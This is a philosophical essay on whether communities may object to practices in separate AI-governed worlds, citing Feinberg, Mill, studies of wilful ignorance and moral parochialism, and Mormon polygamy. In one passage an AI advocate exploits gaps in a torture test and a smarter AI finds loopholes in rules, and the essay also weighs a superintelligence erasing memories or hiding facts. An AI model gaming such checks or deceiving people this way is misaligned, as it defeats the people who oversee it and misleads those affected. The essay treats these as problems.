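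The reply also applies to harmful conduct. *Harm Principles* argues that coercion needs political legitimacy even when the conduct is harmful. *When are We Rightfully Aggrieved?* (2005) quotes the philosopher Gerald Postema, who thought it might be just for the Cambodian dictator Pol Pot to suffer for his sins, but "not right for you or me to exact that suffering". This is persuasive about punishment but much less so about rescue, because a traveller who had no right to punish Pol Pot could still rightly have freed one of his prisoners.

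Separate worlds also make it harder for B to say that A is none of its business. Duff accepts that people may come to see starvation in a distant country as their concern. He leaves open whether this is because they could help without an unreasonable burden or because they share responsibility for causing it. Both reasons could apply to B. If a superintelligence acts for everyone, it could intervene in A with little burden on B. And if B agreed to the arrangement that protects A from outsiders, B is partly responsible for what that protection allows A to do.

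The strength of the reply therefore depends on whom or what the practice wrongs. The moral residue, the part of B's objection that would remain without any distress, may concern victims who never chose to live in A, adults who did choose to, or something sacred or valuable that is not a person. In each case, B needs to know whether the liberal harm principle already covers the objection and, if not, whether anything else gives outsiders the authority to act.

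### Children in a sealed community

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described how AI could help a religious community shut out the rest of the world. Parents who try this now usually fail, because their children grow up and meet other people and the strictest elders eventually die. AI could write thousands of novels that share the community's values and are as gripping as secular bestsellers. It could teach calculus superbly without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child sends. If nobody needed a job, children would not lose a career by growing up in isolation. If medicine ended ageing, the elders of 2025 might still be making the rules a thousand years later.

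In Shlegeris's example, a pastor asks an AI how more contact with AI will affect the congregation. The AI answers that members will lose their faith unless they deliberately use AI to defend it. It recommends content filters, monitoring, and lessons that prepare children to resist doubt. Some families follow the advice and remain believers for a very long time. Shlegeris imagines a homeschooling group in the year 3000 that still teaches that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

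The harm principle covers these children if their upbringing sets back their interests, and it would plainly cover them if the community beat them. But they may be safe, happy and very good at mathematics. Shlegeris himself thinks their parents would have good reason to be afraid, since the outside world could be full of media and people that use AI to manipulate them. Still, the children lose the chance to discover that the elders might be mistaken. Many would never know they had lost it, so a lack of complaints from inside the community would be very weak evidence that all was well.

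Some of Shlegeris's friends expect such communities to open up once people have had enough time to reflect. He doubts it, because he thinks most people would rather give up an AI that contradicted their faith than the faith itself. If he is right, outsiders can't solve the problem just by waiting.

The liberal reply about authority is weak here, because the parents can tell B that how they live is their own business but cannot say quite the same about how their children live for the next thousand years. Still, B also brings up its children to share its beliefs, and A may be just as worried about B's children. B would have a stronger claim to enforce a rule it was willing to live under itself, such as Alexander's compulsory class and free ticket. Even these might not be enough for a child who had been taught for years to ignore the class.

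### Animals and created minds

Animals can't choose a world either. Feinberg's harm principle, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, refers to "persons other than the actor", so it protects animals only if someone extends it to them. There is a good case for extending it, since pain is bad for an animal much as it is for a person. Even Devlin, who thought that respect for liberty required the law to tolerate sex between men in private, thought cruelty to animals should not be tolerated.

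On this view, Feinberg's principled vegetarian would say that he objects to what meat eaters do to animals, not to his own suffering. If he is right about animals, his complaint is an ordinary one about harm and holds at any distance. He should then have no objection if A grows its meat without animals, or if the animals in A's simulation really feel nothing.

Minds created to live in a separate world are a harder case. On a common account, an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose A creates a mind with a narrow, obedient life that is still worth living, and the only alternative was not to create it. The mind is not worse off for existing, so on this account A hasn't harmed it, though many people will feel that A has wronged it. It is hard to explain how an act can wrong someone whose worthwhile existence depends on it. The philosopher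 Derek Parfit named this puzzle the non-identity problem, and Gardner (2014) describes it.

The puzzle arises only for features that a mind could not have existed without. If A creates a mind and then torments it, A could have treated the same mind well, so the torment harms it in the ordinary way. A mind whose life is too miserable to be worth living also has a complaint about its creation. But an eagerness to serve might raise the puzzle, if a mind without it would have been a different mind. The companions in Roko's volcano lair could be an example.

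B could say that people can be wronged without being worse off. Cane reports an argument by two legal philosophers, Stephen Shute and John Gardner, that rape is wrong because it invades a person's sexual autonomy, even when it does the victim no harm. They think the harm principle still allows a law against it, because everyone would be less secure if rape were legal. But a rape victim had a right to refuse before the rapist acted, whereas the mind A created did not exist beforehand to refuse. B may have to conclude that making contented servants is a free-floating evil. A cautious liberal would then have to weigh this evil, and might weigh it heavily, since A could easily have made minds with freer lives.

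### Adults who choose it

Suppose everyone in A is an adult volunteer, and the practice is a gladiatorial contest in which people sometimes die. The harm principle doesn't cover this, because Feinberg counts only harms the victim did not consent to. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that he would let the law prevent people from harming themselves only when their choice is not substantially voluntary.

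B may reasonably doubt that the choices are voluntary. A gladiator who grew up in A, where a superhumanly persuasive AI praised the arena every day, has consented only in a rather weak sense. To find out whether the gladiators have really agreed, somebody would have to talk to them in private and make sure that they could leave. B has good reason to ask for this, and A can't refuse just because the gladiators are adults, since that doesn't show that they agreed.

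If they have, George can still say that they are corrupting themselves. Glod objects that George offers no evidence that the things he condemns, such as pornography and casual sex, are bad for everyone who does them, and relies on intuitions about human nature that many people don't share. Glod also finds a tension in George's argument that a ban on pornography need not damage the self-respect of people who disagree with it, because they can be confident that the law is wrong. He asks why people with healthier attitudes can't be equally confident when there is pornography around. The point is even stronger between worlds, where B's members would never come across A's pornography.

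The arena is harder to dismiss in this way, since there is plenty of evidence that dying is bad for people. But the reply about authority is strongest here. A gladiator can hear B's case, answer it, and stop fighting if B is convincing. B is then like the professor who dislikes tabloids, although the stakes are much higher. B does need a chance to make its case, though, and Alexander's ban on broadcasting to communities that don't want to listen could prevent that. If A's people can refuse to hear any criticism, B has more reason to doubt that they know what they are choosing.

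### Wrongs against no one

Some of B's members may object even if no child, animal or unwilling adult is involved. They may think it wrong to desecrate a corpse or a holy book, or to destroy a beautiful wild planet that nobody lives on. The harm principle doesn't cover these cases.

A believer may answer that desecration does have a victim, namely God. Feinberg doubted this, because judges and legislators don't claim to be victims when someone breaks the law, and if Johnny steals candy from Billy, he wrongs Billy, not the parents who told him not to steal. Feinberg also thought that even if God were the victim, no political leader could credibly claim to act for Him, and God would not need the help. A superintelligence that claimed to act for God would be just as presumptuous.

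But Feinberg was arguing about retribution, and his case is stronger against people who want offenders punished than against people who want the desecration prevented. Someone who catches a falling icon doesn't claim to be punishing anyone on God's behalf. So B can accept everything Feinberg says about retribution and still want A to stop.

Leaving the original relic with B and giving A a perfect copy would satisfy many believers. Others would say that burning the copy in contempt is just as wicked, so no way of dividing the relics would meet their objection.

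B's claim to authority is weakest here because nobody in A needs rescuing and A's people don't accept that the thing is sacred. Mill's appeal to consistency applies too, since A has its own view of the sacred that it could, by the same reasoning, enforce on B. If what A does is an evil, a cautious liberal would still have to give that some weight. But it's difficult to see how B could show this to people who don't already believe it, and a prohibition would certainly take away A's freedom.

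### A world that no outsider could affect

Suppose A settles in a galaxy that the expansion of space later carries so far away that neither B nor the superintelligence can ever reach it, even with a signal. B remembers what A intended to do there and assumes A is doing it.

B can still judge that the practice is wrong. People today condemn the killing in the Roman arena, although nobody can save the gladiators. But they can condemn it without asking anyone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a careful legal moralist would say that immorality is a reason for a prohibition that would be effective in preventing it. A prohibition that could never reach A would prevent nothing, so even a convinced legal moralist would have no reason to enact one. Distance therefore matters because it removes every means of acting on the objection, although it doesn't make the practice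 any less wrong.

In that situation, B's distress is the only thing anyone can still change. The man who called the police would have been right to refuse earplugs while somebody could still stop the beating. If nobody could ever stop it, he might reasonably accept something to help him sleep, though some people would feel they owed it to the child to keep minding.

However, A's world is within reach at first. Someone has to let A leave, and until then B can object specifically to the decision to put A's future victims beyond anyone's help. Adult volunteers could go with fairly little argument if they understood that they could not come back. Children, and any minds that A meant to create after it arrived, could not agree to those terms. If B wanted safeguards for them, such as a guardian AI that travelled with A and that A could not switch off, B would have to insist on them before the ship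 left.

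## Whether objectors want not to know or want the conduct not to happen

A welfarist thinks B wants relief from a feeling, while a moral objector says B wants the practice to stop. Each may be right about some members of B. The proportions matter because a superintelligence could relieve the feeling without interfering with A, just by keeping B from knowing about the practice.

Felt distress is an experience, so it ends when the person stops having it. A preference is frustrated when the world is not as someone wants it to be, and this can happen without the person feeling anything. If a woman wants her husband to be faithful and he is having an affair, he has frustrated her preference even if she never finds out. If she wrongly suspects him, she has the distress without the frustrated preference. B could be in any of four positions:

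| | B believes that A continues | B believes that A has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | distress and frustrated preference | frustrated preference only |
| A has stopped | distress only | neither |

Ignorance moves B from the top left of the table to the top right. It ends B's distress but leaves B's preference that A not engage in the practice as frustrated as before. If A gave up the practice in secret, B would move to the bottom left and would still be upset about something that no longer happened.

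### The forgetting test

To find out whether a person minds knowing about A's practice or minds the practice itself, one could offer them a harmless pill that erases everything they know about it and keeps them from learning about it again. Unlike a pill that dulls distress, it doesn't change how easily such things upset them. Someone who gladly takes it was complaining about a feeling, while someone who refuses, and would rather stay miserable than forget while the practice continues, has a moral objection. The test has to use the answer people give beforehand, since everyone who takes the pill will be content afterwards, including anyone who took it by mistake.

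The test can go wrong in both directions. A person with a strong moral objection may accept the pill if nobody can do anything about A, so the offer should come while B's opinion could still affect what happens. Others will refuse only because they dislike anyone meddling with their memory, or worry about what else a superintelligence might remove. One could check for this by first offering them a pill that erases an irritating advertising jingle. A better check is to ask what they would give up for a secret reform, in which A stops but B's members never learn of it and stay upset. The reform would bring them no relief, so anyone who would give something up for it must care about what happens in A.

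Suppose a man feels sick whenever he thinks about what the gay couple next door do in bed. He would probably take a pill that made him forget about it. A second man sincerely believes, as many people in Northern Ireland did when Dudgeon brought his case, that tolerating homosexual conduct damages a society's moral fabric. He would refuse the pill because the conduct would continue, although he may feel less disgust than the first man does. Both could sign the same petition, and a pollster would count them together.

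Desecration is more complicated because people can be pained by it for different reasons. A devout believer who hears that people in A burn copies of her scripture will probably refuse the pill, and may think that forgetting would add her own betrayal to theirs. Someone who grew up in the same religion and has left it may feel much the same pain while believing that the book is only paper. He can take the pill with a clear conscience because he no longer has an objection. He is also an awkward case for Feinberg, who expected the distress to fade with the belief. A third person may have the practical worry that people who burn a group's scripture may well hate the group, and that it is unwise to forget one's enemies. She would refuse today, but if A moved to a separate world and could no longer reach her, she ought to accept, provided that this was really her reason.

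If the conduct is cruelty to a child, almost everyone would refuse the pill while there was any chance of helping, and would think badly of anyone who took it. Someone's decision to take it would be evidence only about that person. A superintelligence would have just as much reason to stop the cruelty even if every member of B took the pill.

Many answers will be mixed. Suppose a woman in B would give up ten days' income for A to stop and for her to hear about it, seven for A to stop in secret, and three for the pill. If the two parts of her complaint add up, seven tenths of it is moral and the rest is distress. A welfarist who cares only about feelings should then count the three days and ignore the seven. Brubaker would expect the moral part to be larger, since he thinks offence at bare knowledge is slight compared with the depth of the judgement that the act is wrong. Real answers will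 seldom add up so neatly. The woman may be distressed but offer nothing for the pill, because she thinks it shameful to buy peace of mind while the practice continues.

People may also have reasons to lie. If a superintelligence counted only moral objections, someone who was merely disgusted by his neighbours would have an incentive to refuse the pill and claim a moral objection. If it compensated people for distress, sincere moral objectors could gain by describing their convictions as pain. Offering a real pill would give better evidence than asking about an imaginary one, because a bluffer who refused it would stay disgusted. But a group that expected to get A's practice banned might think a few months of disgust worthwhile.

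### Experiments in which people choose not to know

Economists have often let people avoid an unwelcome fact and watched what they did. The best-known experiment is by Dana, Weber and Kuang, in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006). One person chose how much money they and a stranger would get. Yamamoto and Hashimoto recount the results in *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*. Some participants knew they could either take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. Only 26 percent of them took the $6. Others could see only their own payoffs. Taking the $6 might leave the stranger with $5, and they could find out for free by clicking a button. In this group, 44 percent never clicked, and 63 percent took the $6. Apparently a good number of people who would have shared had they known the facts preferred not to learn them.

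Later studies have supported the result. Larson and Capra's comment on the original study, *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009), confirmed it in a double-blind version, which makes it harder to explain the choices as attempts to impress the experimenter. Grossman and Hua's *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (2025) combines fourteen studies that used the game and finds that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45 percent, stayed ignorant, with rates in individual studies ranging from 16 to 73 percent. A broader meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. It finds that 40 percent avoided easily obtainable information about how their actions affected others, and that altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters provided the information. Vu and colleagues think that many of these people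 wanted an excuse to be selfish while keeping a good opinion of themselves.

Some of the ignorance is less deliberate than that. In a 2014 experiment by Zachary Grossman, 42 percent stayed ignorant when they had to press a button to learn the stranger's payoff, but only 25 percent did when they had to say whether they wanted to know. Grossman and Hua think inattention may explain a sizeable part of what looks like avoidance. They also report that people readily click to find out when staying ignorant by default no longer gives them an excuse.

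These experiments are not very close to B's situation. Reynolds (2023) explains in *Why do we engage in wilful ignorance?* that in the studies in the meta-analysis, participants' choices also had consequences for themselves. A participant who clicked might have had to give up a dollar or feel guilty about keeping it. B's members don't profit from A's practice, and nothing they learned about it would show them to be selfish. So the 40 percent doesn't estimate how many of them would take the pill. It does show that a large minority can be comfortable not knowing about something they might object to if they saw it, at least when the stranger could lose only about four dollars.

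Yamamoto and Hashimoto tested whether people look more often when the stranger is in real need. They told some of their 200 Japanese adult participants that the other player had just lost ¥400 of a ¥500 payment. Hearing this had no effect on how many chose to stay ignorant. But it did not measurably increase their sympathy for the other player either, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would respond to serious suffering.

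*The benefit of the doubt* (Stüber, 2019) studies bystanders, whose position is closer to B's. In this version, a third person could punish someone for dividing money selfishly, but could also choose not to find out how they had divided it. A substantial fraction neither looked nor punished, and this was not considered inappropriate under the prevailing social norms. B's members might do the same if they thought that knowing about A would oblige them to do something burdensome.

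*Deliberately ignoring inequality to avoid rejecting unfair offers* (Offer, Mischkowski and colleagues, 2024) studied people who might have been treated unfairly themselves. Its 1,370 participants played a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A player who was offered $1 might not know whether the proposer was splitting $2 or $10, but could find out for free. Of those who had this option, 53 percent chose not to find out. They rejected 6 percent of the offers, while those who looked rejected 39 percent of the unfair ones.

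The chance to stay ignorant did not significantly reduce punishment overall, although the researchers had expected it to. The average rejection rate across people who looked and people who didn't was 21 percent, about the same as among players who were simply told the facts. Offer and colleagues conclude that people who punish unfairness seek out the facts, while those who don't punish avoid them.

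If B's members sorted themselves in the same way, offering them ignorance would make B more comfortable but not much less of a threat to A. Most of those who took the pill would never have done anything about A anyway, and those who would campaign or send a ship would still know about A. This is a guess based on games played for small sums of money, but it fits the forgetting test, which should separate the same two kinds of people.

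### The cosmic block

A superintelligence could produce much of the pill's effect by controlling information. In the discussion of ELYSIUM, the plan for a separate utopia for each person, Roko suggests a "cosmic block". The people in one utopia could prevent some or all others from knowing anything about them except the results of specified tests, such as whether torture is happening there. Roko wanted it mainly for protection, since an AI can't set out to hurt a stranger it doesn't know exists. It would also leave B with very little to be offended by.

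Under the cosmic block, A decides whether B may know, so the block would impose ignorance on every member of B, including those who would have refused the pill if they could choose whether to forget, as they can in the forgetting test.

The tests also require an inspector. To certify that nobody in A is being tortured, the inspector must be able to look into every house, and perhaps every mind, in a world that wanted privacy. A superintelligence is the obvious candidate, because it could look at everything and tell B only whether A had passed. It could also stop any practice that failed, so that B would only ever hear that every world had passed. This is a good solution for practices that both communities condemn.

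Testing works much less well for practices that A and B disagree about, because the superintelligence can't let a practice continue in secret and also honestly assure B that it isn't happening. Suppose B asks for a test of whether anyone in A eats meat. If the superintelligence runs the test and reports the answer, B learns what the block was supposed to conceal. If it doesn't, B gets no reassurance about what it cares about most. If it runs the test and stops anyone who fails, it imposes B's view on A.

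Even an agreed test depends on definitions. Cederborg, who criticised ELYSIUM in the comments, imagines a man called Bob who believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, including a man called Steve. Bob's AI advocate designs OldSteve, a mind that Steve would regard as a version of himself. OldSteve thinks it is his duty to exist, so he enthusiastically consents to his own creation. He then suffers horribly because of the way his mind works. Since nobody is torturing him, his suffering doesn't count under the test for torture, and the block keeps Steve from learning about something he would want to stop. Cederborg doubts that closing this gap would help, because an AI cleverer than the people who wrote the rules would find another.

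Roko replies that the AIs enforcing the rules need not be weaker than Bob's advocate. Bob also couldn't ask for OldSteve if the block had deleted Steve from his memory, although Roko concedes that the advocate might torment someone with a similar personality instead. A better reply might be to drop the checklist and let the inspector judge how each life is going. An inspector who examined OldSteve's experiences would notice that he was in agony, whatever the cause. The inspector would still need a view about people who suffer willingly, and B may not share it. A hermit in A who starves himself for God, for example, might look rather like OldSteve.

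B might trust the results more if some of its own members took part. Yampolskiy points out that software versions of people would be easy to reset to an earlier memory state. A volunteer from B could therefore enter A as software, report only whether A was acceptable, and then return to a state from before the visit. B would then have a report from someone who shares its values. But if the volunteer said A was unacceptable, B would be just as upset as before, without knowing what it was upset about.

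### What people imagine about hidden worlds

In the experiments, people who avoided the facts could tell themselves that the $6 option might be harmless, because it really might have left the stranger with $5. B could say something similar about a single hidden world, but not about a large number of them. If each of 10,000 hidden worlds independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the practice, the chance that none does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. B could then be practically certain that the practice was going on somewhere, which is enough for bare-knowledge offence.

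A defender of the block can reply that B would know very little about the conduct. B would not know who was doing it or where, and nobody would ever see a photograph. Most people can enjoy their lives while knowing that somebody somewhere is committing a murder. The test results would also rule out some of the worst possibilities. These limits are probably enough to protect most of the people whose only complaint is a feeling. They won't be enough for people who brood, and to protect them the superintelligence would have to hide the whole arrangement.

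### Whether concealment wrongs B

Concealment may also wrong the people it calms. Some of B's members would rather be miserable than forget. If the superintelligence erased their knowledge anyway, it would be treating their conviction as a symptom. They would also lose any chance to argue with A or to find out that they had misjudged it.

A stronger block makes this worse. Roko wants Bob's advocate not to know that Steve exists, but Cederborg points out that the superintelligence would then have to delete Bob's memories of Steve and of every conversation about him, thoroughly enough that a clever AI could not reconstruct them. Two friends who nearly stopped speaking after a quarrel about Steve might have no idea why they had behaved so differently since. ELYSIUM also depends on working out what people would want after more thought, which would be harder for people with large gaps in their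 memories.

The best reply is that B has no general right to know how other people live. A couple who draw their curtains are not deceiving their neighbours, and A can keep quiet about its private life for the same reason. This defends A's silence, and probably also a superintelligence that declines to answer questions about A, but not one that gives false answers or erases what B already knows. Privacy also doesn't justify silence about a practice that wrongs someone, so even a block that relied only on silence would be no easier to defend than the tests meant to find the victims.

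B's members could also consent to their own ignorance. Some people ask their doctor not to tell them the result of a genetic test, and the doctor does not wrong them by staying silent. A superintelligence could keep a public register of what goes on in each world and let people decide whether to read it. Those who would have taken the pill could choose not to. A would lose some privacy, but Alexander's rule that every child must learn about the other communities requires something like a register anyway.

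The superintelligence would have to be careful how it offered the choice. In Grossman's experiment, more people looked when the screen simply asked them whether they wanted to know. A superintelligence that wanted B to be quiet could open the register only to people who asked, but then it would be hard to tell how many of B's members had really wanted not to know.

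## Whether distance weakens the objection

Even if nobody hides A's practice from B, B's members may mind it less the further away A moves. They might judge the practice less wrong, feel less upset about it, or do less to stop it. Psychologists have mostly tested the first, because it is easy to ask people how wrong something is. History is more informative about what people do. There is less evidence about how upset people feel, which is a problem for welfarists because that is what they need to measure.

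### Harmless acts in a foreign country

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife and Porto Alegre. In each city they spoke to 30 university students, 30 poorer and less educated adults, and 60 children. The adults heard five stories, each about a private act chosen to be offensive but harmless. A woman cuts up her old flag and cleans the bathroom with it. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A son breaks a promise to visit his dead mother's grave. A man has sex with a supermarket chicken before cooking it for dinner.

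The interviewers asked whether the act hurt anyone, whether it would bother the listener to see it, and whether somebody should stop or punish the person. They then described two foreign countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK or one of them was bad or wrong. The table gives the adults' answers, averaged over the five stories.

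| Adults | Would be bothered to see it | Would stop or punish it | Call it wrong even where it is customary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 61% | 63% | 70% |
| Recife, students | 50% | 35% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 63% | 57% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 44% | 34% | 29% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 73% | 63% | 63% |
| Philadelphia, students | 65% | 19% | 14% |

Separate worlds would suit people like the Philadelphia students. Most of the acts would bother them if they had to watch, but they seldom wanted to stop anyone and hardly ever condemned the act as a foreign custom. Even with the kissing siblings, whom 57 percent would have stopped or punished, only 17 percent called the foreign custom wrong.

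The poorer adults answered very differently. In all three cities, they condemned the foreign custom at least as often as they wanted to stop the person in the story. They were mostly not thinking of victims. Across all the adults, only 13 percent of answers named anyone who might be hurt other than the person doing the act. When Haidt and colleagues kept only the cases that a listener had called both harmless and bothersome, the share who condemned the foreign custom rose only from 44 to 47 percent. Many people therefore seem to have moral objections to harmless conduct that are no weaker when it happens in another country.

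Applying this to A and B raises some problems. The act in the question about foreign countries is both far away and customary, so the students may have excused it because of the custom rather than the distance. That would still help A, whose practice is both. The interviewers also never asked whether anyone should interfere in the foreign country, and a person can call a custom bad without wanting anyone to interfere. Finally, thirty people is a small group, especially when the researchers recruited one of the groups outside a McDonald's.

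### Harmful acts far away

For *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler and colleagues (2015) interviewed between 30 and 49 people at each of seven sites, one in California, one in Ukraine, and five in small communities in Bolivia, Ecuador, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia. They asked about acts with obvious victims, such as a rape and a man battering his wife without provocation. People rated each act on a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good, and about 95 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "extremely bad". They then rated each act again, supposing that it had happened far away, that it had happened long ago, or that a local leader approved of it.

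In all seven societies, people judged the acts less severely when they had happened far away or long ago. The researchers call this moral parochialism and offer an evolutionary explanation. Condemning a wrongdoer is risky, because he or his friends may hit back. The main benefit is a better reputation among the people one lives with, so humans had little reason to evolve strong feelings about strangers' misdeeds.

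Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, reanalysed the same data to count how many people had changed their minds. When an act was set far away, between 83 and 98 percent of the judgements that it was wrong still held, depending on the site, and between 57 and 82 percent did not soften by even one step. Piazza and Sousa thought it was a mistake to base a theory of human nature on a minority of answers, and saw little significance in a shift from "extremely bad" to "bad".

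Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that they had never expected people to approve of distant cruelty, only to be less troubled by it. They reported that, for distant acts, more than eleven times as many people softened their judgement as hardened it. They compared their short invented stories to rubber snakes. If a quarter of people everywhere were frightened by a rubber snake and nobody by a frayed electrical cord, that would be good evidence of an evolved fear of snakes, and real snakes would presumably frighten many more.

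The ratio of eleven to one is hard to reconcile with Piazza and Sousa's finding that, among people who went on condemning the act, 16 percent softened and 10 percent hardened, averaged over distance, time and authority. The two teams counted somewhat different things, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap. The disagreement matters less for A and B than it did to the researchers, because researchers on both sides accept that some people soften and that most go on condemning. B might still want a practice stopped after coming to call it "bad" instead of "extremely bad".

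A later study gives a better idea of the size of the effect because it used a nine-point scale, on which 1 is extremely bad and 5 is neither good nor bad. In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) stopped people on the street in Los Angeles and Seoul and read them six of the same stories. The 69 people in Los Angeles rated the acts 1.98 on average at home and 2.23 in a distant society. For the 52 people in Seoul, the averages were 2.01 and 2.61. Distance therefore moved the average about 8 percent of the way to indifference in Los Angeles and about 20 percent in Seoul. If B's members were like these people, they would judge cruelty in a distant society somewhat less harshly than cruelty at home, but they would still condemn it.

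The evolutionary explanation offers A only limited reassurance. B's members would still live among one another in their separate world, and could win admiration there by denouncing A without any risk of retaliation. If condemnation depends on what people gain and lose by it, that may make A a rather good target. Fessler and colleagues expect people to be even more parochial when punishing wrongdoers requires some sacrifice, which is plausible today. But a superintelligence might be able to intervene anywhere, and then B would only need to ask it to.

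### Whether distance can make people harsher

Some psychologists have argued the opposite, that distance makes moral judgment harsher. According to construal level theory, people think about remote things in general terms and about near things in detail. They might think about love when a wedding is a year away, and about what to wear when it is tomorrow. *Judging near and distant virtue and vice* (Eyal, Liberman and Trope, 2008) argues that moral principles are general and excuses are particular, so people will apply their principles more strictly to distant acts. If this is right, B would give A's excuses less weight as A moved away and judge A more harshly.

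In one experiment, 58 people read three stories in the style of Haidt's, including one about a brother and sister who have sex once, using two kinds of contraception, and tell nobody. Those who imagined the events happening the next year judged them more harshly than those who imagined them happening the next day. In another experiment, with 40 people, those who took someone else's point of view were harsher than those who focused on their own thoughts and feelings.

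The result about time has not held up. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, repeated the experiment with 36 American students, using the same materials in translation, and found the reverse. The students judged the acts more harshly when they were to happen the next day. Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, then repeated it with 116 students in Belgrade. On a scale from −5 (very wrong) to +5 (completely acceptable), the average was −2.44 for the next day and −2.32 for the next year, which is no real difference. Pooling the data from all 210 participants in Israel, the United States and Serbia showed no effect either.

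The result about point of view did replicate. Žeželj and Jokić asked 105 students to judge six acts either from their own viewpoint or from that of a specific person they knew. On a five-point scale of wrongness, the acts averaged 3.47 from the students' own viewpoint and 3.91 from the other person's. This is a sizeable difference, but it is not obvious what it means for B, because judging an act from the viewpoint of someone you know isn't the same as learning that strangers have committed it.

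Discussing the replication in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*, Gong and Medin noted that none of the studies of temporal distance had checked whether thinking about next year made people think more abstractly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, by Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), has since tested that step for several kinds of distance in a much larger sample of 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions, though it did not test moral judgement. In earlier work, people who imagined an event in a faraway place described actions more abstractly, by 0.55 standard deviations. Among the 2,973 people who took this part of the new study, the difference was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

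So there is little reason to fear that moving A away would make B harsher, at least in the way Eyal and colleagues suggested. The better evidence suggests that distance makes some people modestly less harsh. But that evidence comes from hypothetical acts that participants didn't have to live with, and most of it concerns acts with victims. None of these experiments told people about a real, continuing practice they detested, moved it further away, and measured how upset they were a year later. The closest evidence we have is what happened when communities really did live far apart.

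### Polygamy in Utah

Mill discussed one such community, the Mormons, in *On Liberty* (1859). Mobs had driven them out of Missouri and Illinois and killed their founder, Joseph Smith. In 1847 they settled in the desert around the Great Salt Lake, about a thousand miles beyond the frontier, and in 1852 they announced that some of their men had several wives. British newspapers published outraged articles, and one writer proposed a "civilizade" against them.

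Mill loathed polygamy. He thought it broke the principle of liberty outright, because it bound women to their husbands without binding the husbands equally to them. But he pointed out that Mormon women entered it as voluntarily as other women entered other marriages, and that the Mormons asked no other country to recognise these unions. By leaving, they had already conceded more to other people's hostility than anyone could fairly demand. He could see no principle but tyranny on which to stop them living there under whatever laws they liked, on three conditions:

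- they committed no aggression against other nations;
- anyone dissatisfied with their ways was perfectly free to leave;
- the people who suffered under their laws did not ask outsiders for help.

Mill argued that outsiders should not force Mormons to give up polygamy just because it was "a scandal to persons some thousands of miles distant", though they could send missionaries to preach against it. As Ten explains, Mill's principle rules out punishment and compulsion but leaves people free to argue, persuade and plead.

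This is close to the case for giving A a separate world, and Utah shows how much depends on the conditions. Mill also called the Mormons the first people to make the place habitable, although Utes and Shoshones already lived in the region. A newly built habitat would at least have no earlier inhabitants.

Mill was writing about British opinion. Americans had more than a scandal to complain of, because Utah was American territory. The Mormons had settled there when it was part of Mexico, and the United States acquired it in 1848 after a war. In 1857, after federal officials reported that the Mormons were defying them, President James Buchanan sent about 2,500 soldiers to install a new governor in place of Brigham Young, the head of the church. Mormon militiamen burned the army's supply wagons. That September, at Mountain Meadows, militiamen also killed about 120 emigrants bound for California.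 The two sides settled in 1858, when the Mormons accepted the governor and Buchanan pardoned them. Polygamy continued, which suggests that the expedition was mainly about who governed Utah.

Congress took longer to attack polygamy itself:

- In 1862 the Morrill Act made bigamy a crime in the territories, but local juries would not convict and the government hardly enforced it.
- In 1879 the Supreme Court upheld that law in *Reynolds v. United States*, holding that the constitution protects religious belief but does not excuse people from the criminal law.
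- In 1882 the Edmunds Act made it an offence for a man merely to live with more than one woman, and barred polygamists from voting, holding office and sitting on juries.
- In 1887 the Edmunds–Tucker Act dissolved the church as a corporation and let the government seize most of its property.

More than a thousand men went to prison. In 1890 the Mormon church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced that he would obey the law and advise other Mormons to do the same. Utah became a state in 1896, with a constitution that banned polygamy forever.

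Some of this was bare-knowledge offence. Most Americans had never met a polygamous family, yet many were revolted by polygamy. In *Reynolds*, Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that it had "always been odious" to the nations of northern and western Europe. But campaigners also spoke constantly of victims. The trial judge had told the jury to think of the innocent women and children who would suffer if polygamy spread, and the Supreme Court found no fault with the instruction. Ann Eliza Young, who had left Brigham Young, toured the country in the 1870s describing the misery of plural wives. She had suffered herself and was asking outsiders for help, so the case for leaving Utah alone had become weaker on Mill's own terms.

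Thousands of other Mormon women met in Salt Lake City in 1870 to protest against a bill to suppress polygamy. In the 1880s Congress paid for a refuge in the city for women who wanted to leave polygamous marriages, and very few came. Perhaps most wives were content, or perhaps they were afraid of losing their children or had been taught that they would not reach heaven if they left. Outsiders could not tell which, and B would have the same difficulty with A.

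Political rivalry is easier to see, because the church directed its members' votes and much of the economy, and non-Mormons in Utah resented it. Women in Utah had been able to vote since 1870, and the law of 1887 took that right away from all of them, including those who had nothing to do with polygamy. The change makes more sense as a way to weaken a church whose women voted as it wished than as a way to rescue women from oppression. Congress also governed the territory, so its members could feel complicit in whatever they failed to stop, and admitting Utah as a state would have meant sharing a legislature with polygamists.

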